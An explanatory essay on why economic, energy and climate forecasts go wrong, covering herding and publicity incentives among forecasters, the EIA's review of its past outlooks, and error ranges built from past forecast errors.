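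How much forecasters should revise also seems to depend on the horizon. The economists Halperin and Mazlish studied average survey forecasts of economic variables from 89 countries. They found that forecasters revised too little for horizons of up to a year and too much for horizons of two years or more. South Korea's statistical office may have revised too much in its 2023 forecast of births. Halperin and Mazlish also found that, at every horizon, unusually high forecasts were too high and unusually low ones too low, which supports pulling economic forecasts towards the norm.

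Modellers have limited time, so they give most of it to the largest items. That is sensible if the items grow at similar rates. But an item that starts at 1% of a total and grows by 29% a year will make up 9.5% of it after ten years if the total grows by 3% a year. Modellers should therefore rank items by their possible size at the end of the forecast. Even a rough allowance can be enough, like the one US agriculture department economists made for India's new farm programmes.

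Clearance is harder to judge. Reviewers catch mistakes, but they can also remove a finding because it is unwelcome. IMF staff felt pressure to conform before 2008, and the United States threatened to leave the International Energy Agency over its forecasts of peak demand for fossil fuels. But such pressure probably doesn't explain the errors that official forecasters share, because more independent forecasters made much the same ones. By law, the Energy Information Administration's forecasts need no approval from any other American official, according to its *AEO2026 Release Presentation* (2026), yet the agency also underestimated solar power. Private economists missed nearly the same recessions as the IMF.

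### Why a manager might copy a colleague

Colleagues can influence a forecast without reviewing it. The economist John Maynard Keynes wrote that it is "better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally" (reproduced by Marketplace, 2008). Scharfstein and Stein showed in *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990) how concern for reputation could lead managers to copy each other's investments and ignore good evidence of their own.

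In Scharfstein and Stein's model, two managers decide in turn whether to invest. Each has private evidence about whether the investment will succeed. Able managers get informative evidence and the others get noise, but neither manager knows whether they are able. Both care only about convincing employers of their ability. Employers see both decisions and later learn whether investing was a good idea. Scharfstein and Stein also assumed that able managers tend to see the same evidence, so agreement makes both managers look able.

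In an invented example, half of managers are able. Able managers all see the same evidence, which is right 70% of the time, while each of the others has evidence no better than a coin toss. Before anyone sees evidence, the investment is equally likely to succeed or fail. The first manager invests, but the second has evidence that the investment will fail. The table gives the probability that employers will then put on the second manager being able, if they assume that each decision reflects that manager's own evidence.

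| Second manager's choice | Investment succeeds | Investment fails |
|---|---|---|
| Copies and invests | 64% | 53% |
| Follows own evidence and declines | 20% | 47% |

The two managers' evidence cancels out, so success and failure are still equally likely. The second manager's reputation averages 58% after copying and 33% after declining. As Keynes said, being wrong with others leaves a slightly better reputation (53%) than being right alone (47%). Employers who understand the temptation to copy will learn nothing from the second decision, so they would be mistaken to count it as a second opinion.

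Scharfstein and Stein believed that this copying required able managers to see similar evidence. In a comment on their paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that this is true only when the investment's starting odds have one exact value. If the managers' evidence is independent, a manager's reputation depends only on being right. When the odds start even and the evidence conflicts, the second manager has no reason to prefer either choice. But if the investment started with a 55% chance of success, conflicting evidence leaves it at 55%, and the second manager does better to invest, even if their own evidence is unfavorable.

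This second kind of copying may do no harm, because the first manager's decision contains real information that a sensible person would use even with no reputation to protect. The copying becomes harmful when failure would cost much more than success would earn, because a manager who cares only about being right ignores the difference.

Neither version explains why forecasters would agree that no break is coming. The second manager follows the first in either direction, so the same incentive could spread a false alarm, such as the recession that most economists forecast for 2023. Forecasters who read the same data will also agree without copying anyone, so herding is very hard to prove from forecasts alone.

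### Why some forecasters stand apart

The consensus forecast is public and more accurate than almost any individual's. Why, then, does anyone publish something different? Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, proposed that employers pay forecasters partly for publicity. In an earlier version of the paper, a forecaster's pay is

pay = base − s × (error)² + b × publicity

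In one model of forecasting, all forecasters have the same information and know what the others are forecasting. Those who get the outcome exactly right share a fixed amount of publicity. The model includes separate measures of how much the employer cares about accuracy and about publicity.

Forecasters all predict the mean if only accuracy matters, but if only publicity matters, they spread out in proportion to the probability of each outcome. Suppose there are 80 forecasters, and growth will be 0%, 2% or 4%, with chances of 20%, 60% and 20%. Then 16 forecast 0%, 48 forecast 2% and 16 forecast 4%. If fewer than 16 chose 0%, each of them could expect a larger share of the publicity, so others would switch to 0%.

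When employers value both, the number who forecast an outcome x is

P × f(x) / (k + r × (x − mean)²)

where P is the value of the publicity, f(x) is the probability of x, and r is s divided by b. The value of k makes the numbers add up to the total. If r is large enough for a distance of two points to double the bottom of the fraction, the split becomes 10, 60 and 10.

When growth turns out to be 0%, journalists will find at least ten economists who predicted it. In this model, those ten knew no more than the other seventy. A few correct forecasts of a break are therefore poor evidence that it was predictable, unless the same people had been right before.

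Laster and colleagues tested the model on 1,197 forecasts of American growth that 129 firms gave to the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* each December from 1976 to 1995. Banks and industrial companies, which mostly want forecasts for their own planning or their clients, stayed closest to the consensus. Independent forecasters, who gain most from publicity, strayed furthest, but in both directions, so the average forecast hardly differed between most industries.

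The consensus forecast was more accurate than all but one of the 38 firms with long records, and its typical error was 22% smaller than the average firm's. Four firms beat it in the first half of the period and ten in the second, but none beat it in both. Luck alone would have produced about one firm that did, so these figures show no sign of lasting skill.

Forecasters may instead be overconfident and give the consensus too little weight. The differences between industries fit the publicity explanation better, but they don't rule out overconfidence, because overconfident people may be more likely to set up their own firms.

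### Age and employer

Lamont (2002), in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, asked whether forecasters become bolder as they get older. Young economists might make extreme forecasts to attract attention and turn cautious later, or they might wait until they are established to take risks. The data were *Business Week*'s year-end forecasts from 1971 to 1992 by 118 economists and 15 statistical models (University of Chicago Magazine, *The Numbers Game*, 1996). As economists gained experience, their growth forecasts became less accurate and moved away from the consensus, by another 0.22 percentage points every ten years.

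Ownership may matter more than age. The gap changed little among forecasters who stayed with one employer but widened sharply among 11 who founded consulting firms under their own names. Lamont attributed the difference to owners' greater desire for publicity. If ownership does matter more, the result for age depends heavily on those 11 people.

The effect is also small compared with the errors forecasters make before recessions. Thirty years of experience would move a forecast by about 0.7 points, but forecasts made the year before a recession were typically several points too high. That extra boldness makes a forecast stand out in a magazine but leaves it far from predicting a slump.

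*Business Week* named its forecasters, while the Philadelphia Fed's Survey of Professional Forecasters keeps them anonymous. *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) reports results from the Fed's survey that contradict Lamont's, and suggests that a difference in method between the surveys could explain the conflict. Anonymity is an obvious candidate, since economists gain no publicity from forecasts that nobody can trace to them.

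Stock analysts exaggerate their differences too. Chen and Jiang, in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*, found that analysts forecasting company earnings give too much weight to their private information on average. They do so more when their forecast is more favourable than the consensus, and may give it too little weight when their forecast is less favourable. The distortion grows when analysts have more to gain from it, which overconfidence alone doesn't easily explain. Hong and Kubik found that accurate analysts were more likely to move to a prestigious firm, but that among equally accurate analysts, the optimists did better. Accuracy mattered less to analysts' careers, and optimism more, when they covered shares their own firm was helping to sell.

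Economists also appear to overweight their own judgement. *Belief Distortions and Macroeconomic Fluctuations* (Bianchi, Ludvigson and Ma, 2022) found this pattern by comparing professional forecasts with those of a machine-learning program that used public data.

Individual forecasters can overreact to news even when the consensus changes too slowly. *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior* documents both patterns in surveys of economists. Suppose a piece of news justifies cutting a growth forecast by one point, but only four economists in ten have noticed it so far. If each of the four cuts by 1.5 points, they have overreacted, yet the average forecast has fallen by only 0.6 points. Spreading the news faster would be better than telling all the economists to be bolder, which would make the individual forecasts worse.

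These studies cover business economists and stock analysts, whose employers can profit from attention. None tested energy agencies or population offices. An official forecaster who departs from the consensus probably gains less from being right and loses more from being wrong, which would favour staying with it, but that is an inference from the models.

### Scientists and dramatic findings

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, describe a similar caution among climate scientists, who are often accused of exaggeration. They argue that scientists have tended to underestimate the effects of global warming, particularly in the IPCC's assessments of physical science, and call this "erring on the side of least drama". Their examples include forecasts of ozone loss over the Arctic and of the possible break-up of the West Antarctic ice sheet. They suggest the norms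 of science itself, such as restraint, scepticism and moderation, as possible causes. They also mention overestimates, which they consider less frequent.

Scientific norms that demand strong evidence can bias a forecast even when each decision to exclude a process seems reasonable. Suppose ten separate processes might each raise the sea by 3 centimetres, and each has a 60% chance of being real. A panel that includes only well-established processes leaves out all ten, although their expected contribution is 18 centimetres. Demanding strong evidence is the right rule for deciding what science has established, but someone building a sea wall needs a best estimate, which should include those 18 centimetres.

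Science Feedback, which asks scientists to check media claims, published objections to a newspaper article that claimed scientists had badly underestimated climate change. Alexis Berg, a climate researcher at Harvard, replied that projections had been broadly consistent since at least the 1980s. The article's claim was broader than the one Brysse and colleagues make. Scientists could have projected average warming well and still underestimated its effect on ice.

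A stronger reason for doubt is that Brysse and colleagues studied selected cases. Measuring how common the bias is would require listing all the projections in a set of reports before checking any of them, then counting the errors in each direction. Campaigners and commentators have also predicted climate catastrophes that did not happen by the dates they gave, so the public does not hear only cautious forecasts, even if scientists are cautious.

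### Publishing a record of past errors

Few forecasting bodies examine their own record as openly as the Energy Information Administration. In its latest review, from March 2026, the agency found that successive outlooks had projected that American energy use would grow, but it stayed fairly flat from the mid-2000s. The agency attributes the gap to efficiency laws passed after the forecasts were made, the 2008 financial crisis, the pandemic and a shift towards less energy-intensive industries.

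The review also describes a break that the no-new-policy rule cannot explain. From around 2008, longer horizontal wells and better hydraulic fracturing made it much cheaper to extract gas from shale. Gas production grew faster than in nearly all the agency's projections. In some years it exceeded even the scenario designed to show abundant oil and gas. Cheap gas then displaced coal, so the coal projections were too high.

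Some projections were accurate partly by luck. Electricity prices stayed close to the agency's main case because cheaper gas and renewables offset higher spending on equipment and on complying with environmental rules. A forecaster who saw only the price record might conclude that the model represented the power industry better than it did.

Earlier reviews concentrated on tables of percentage errors for the main case. The new edition has charts for several cases and a data file covering most of the scenarios published since 2005. Outsiders can now check far more, but the text gives only the direction of the errors, so a casual reader learns less about their size.

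The agency did not test whether the reviews have made the outlooks more accurate. A fair test would need an estimate of how accurate the outlooks would have been without the reviews. Simply comparing early and late errors could mislead, because some periods are much easier to forecast than others.

The agency has at least acted on the problem. According to Nystrom (2025), in *What we're looking for in the new Annual Energy Outlook*, it skipped its 2024 outlook to improve a model that had mostly underestimated low-carbon energy and overestimated high-carbon energy. The new model's medium-term projections are too recent to check.

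In 2026 the EIA also changed the name of its main projection from "Reference case" to "Counterfactual Baseline", as Synapse Energy's *AEO 2026 shows the growing importance of electricity affordability across the economy* (2026) notes. Its head, Tristan Abbey, described the outlook as "not a set of predictions", according to RealEstateRama's *EIA releases the Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026). The new name may discourage people from using the projection as a forecast, but it doesn't indicate what they should use instead.

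### Error ranges and alternative scenarios

A simple way to add a range to a forecast is to assume that its error will be about as large as past errors. If an agency's projections five years ahead have typically missed by 8%, the new projection gets a standard deviation of 8%, and the 95% range is roughly 16% either way. *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting* (Kaack, Apt and colleagues, 2017) applied this method to the Energy Information Administration's outlooks for 18 quantities, including fuel prices, coal production and electricity sales. It estimated the ranges from early errors and tested them on the outlooks published from 2003 to 2014.

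A bell curve based on past errors scored better than the agency's own high and low scenarios for all 18 quantities. The score rewards a range for being narrow as well as for containing the outcome. On average, the span between the highest and lowest scenarios contained only 14% of the outcomes.

The agency had never attached probabilities to its scenarios, so it had not promised a higher figure. But many readers take the highest and lowest scenarios as the limits of what is likely, and on this record that is a serious mistake. The gap between them also varied greatly between editions and tended to be wider when the agency published more scenarios, so it partly reflected the number of model runs.

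Adding scenarios helps little if they all share an assumption that turns out to be wrong, as happened with solar costs and installations. Scenarios can show how a result depends on an assumption, and Kaack and colleagues recommend publishing them alongside an error range.

Past errors were much less useful for correcting the forecast itself. When Kaack and colleagues shifted the agency's projections by its typical past error, most became less accurate. The exceptions were coal production and household energy use. Eva and Winkler found much the same in surveys of economists. Most of the biases researchers had identified seemed unstable, and correcting for them would not have helped a forecaster with only the information available at the time. The average error in interest rate forecasts was an exception.

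That should discourage forecasters from automatically adding their last error to the next forecast. Solar forecasts are the obvious exception, because their errors were all in the same direction and had identifiable causes in the method. Without such a cause, a run of errors in one direction may end.

In the test by Kaack and colleagues, assuming no change from the latest value beat the agency's main projection for 10 of the 18 quantities. They attribute this to a decade in which several long trends flattened out, so it does not show that assuming no change is generally the better method. Extending a straight line through the previous seven years also did significantly better for eight quantities, but they had chosen seven years because it worked best in the test period.

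The study's 18 quantities did not include wind or solar power, so it did not test error ranges on the technologies where energy forecasters missed the largest changes. An error range around a flat solar forecast would have shown readers that the forecast was unreliable, but the range would still have been centred on the wrong value. Kaack and colleagues add that the record contains only about 30 outlooks and that a bell curve may understate the chance of extreme errors.

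An error range also depends on which years the past errors come from. The New York Fed's economists used errors from the calm years before 2007, which made the Great Recession look nearly impossible. Forecasters who want a range to allow for breaks need errors from years that include breaks, even if they have to use an earlier period or another country.
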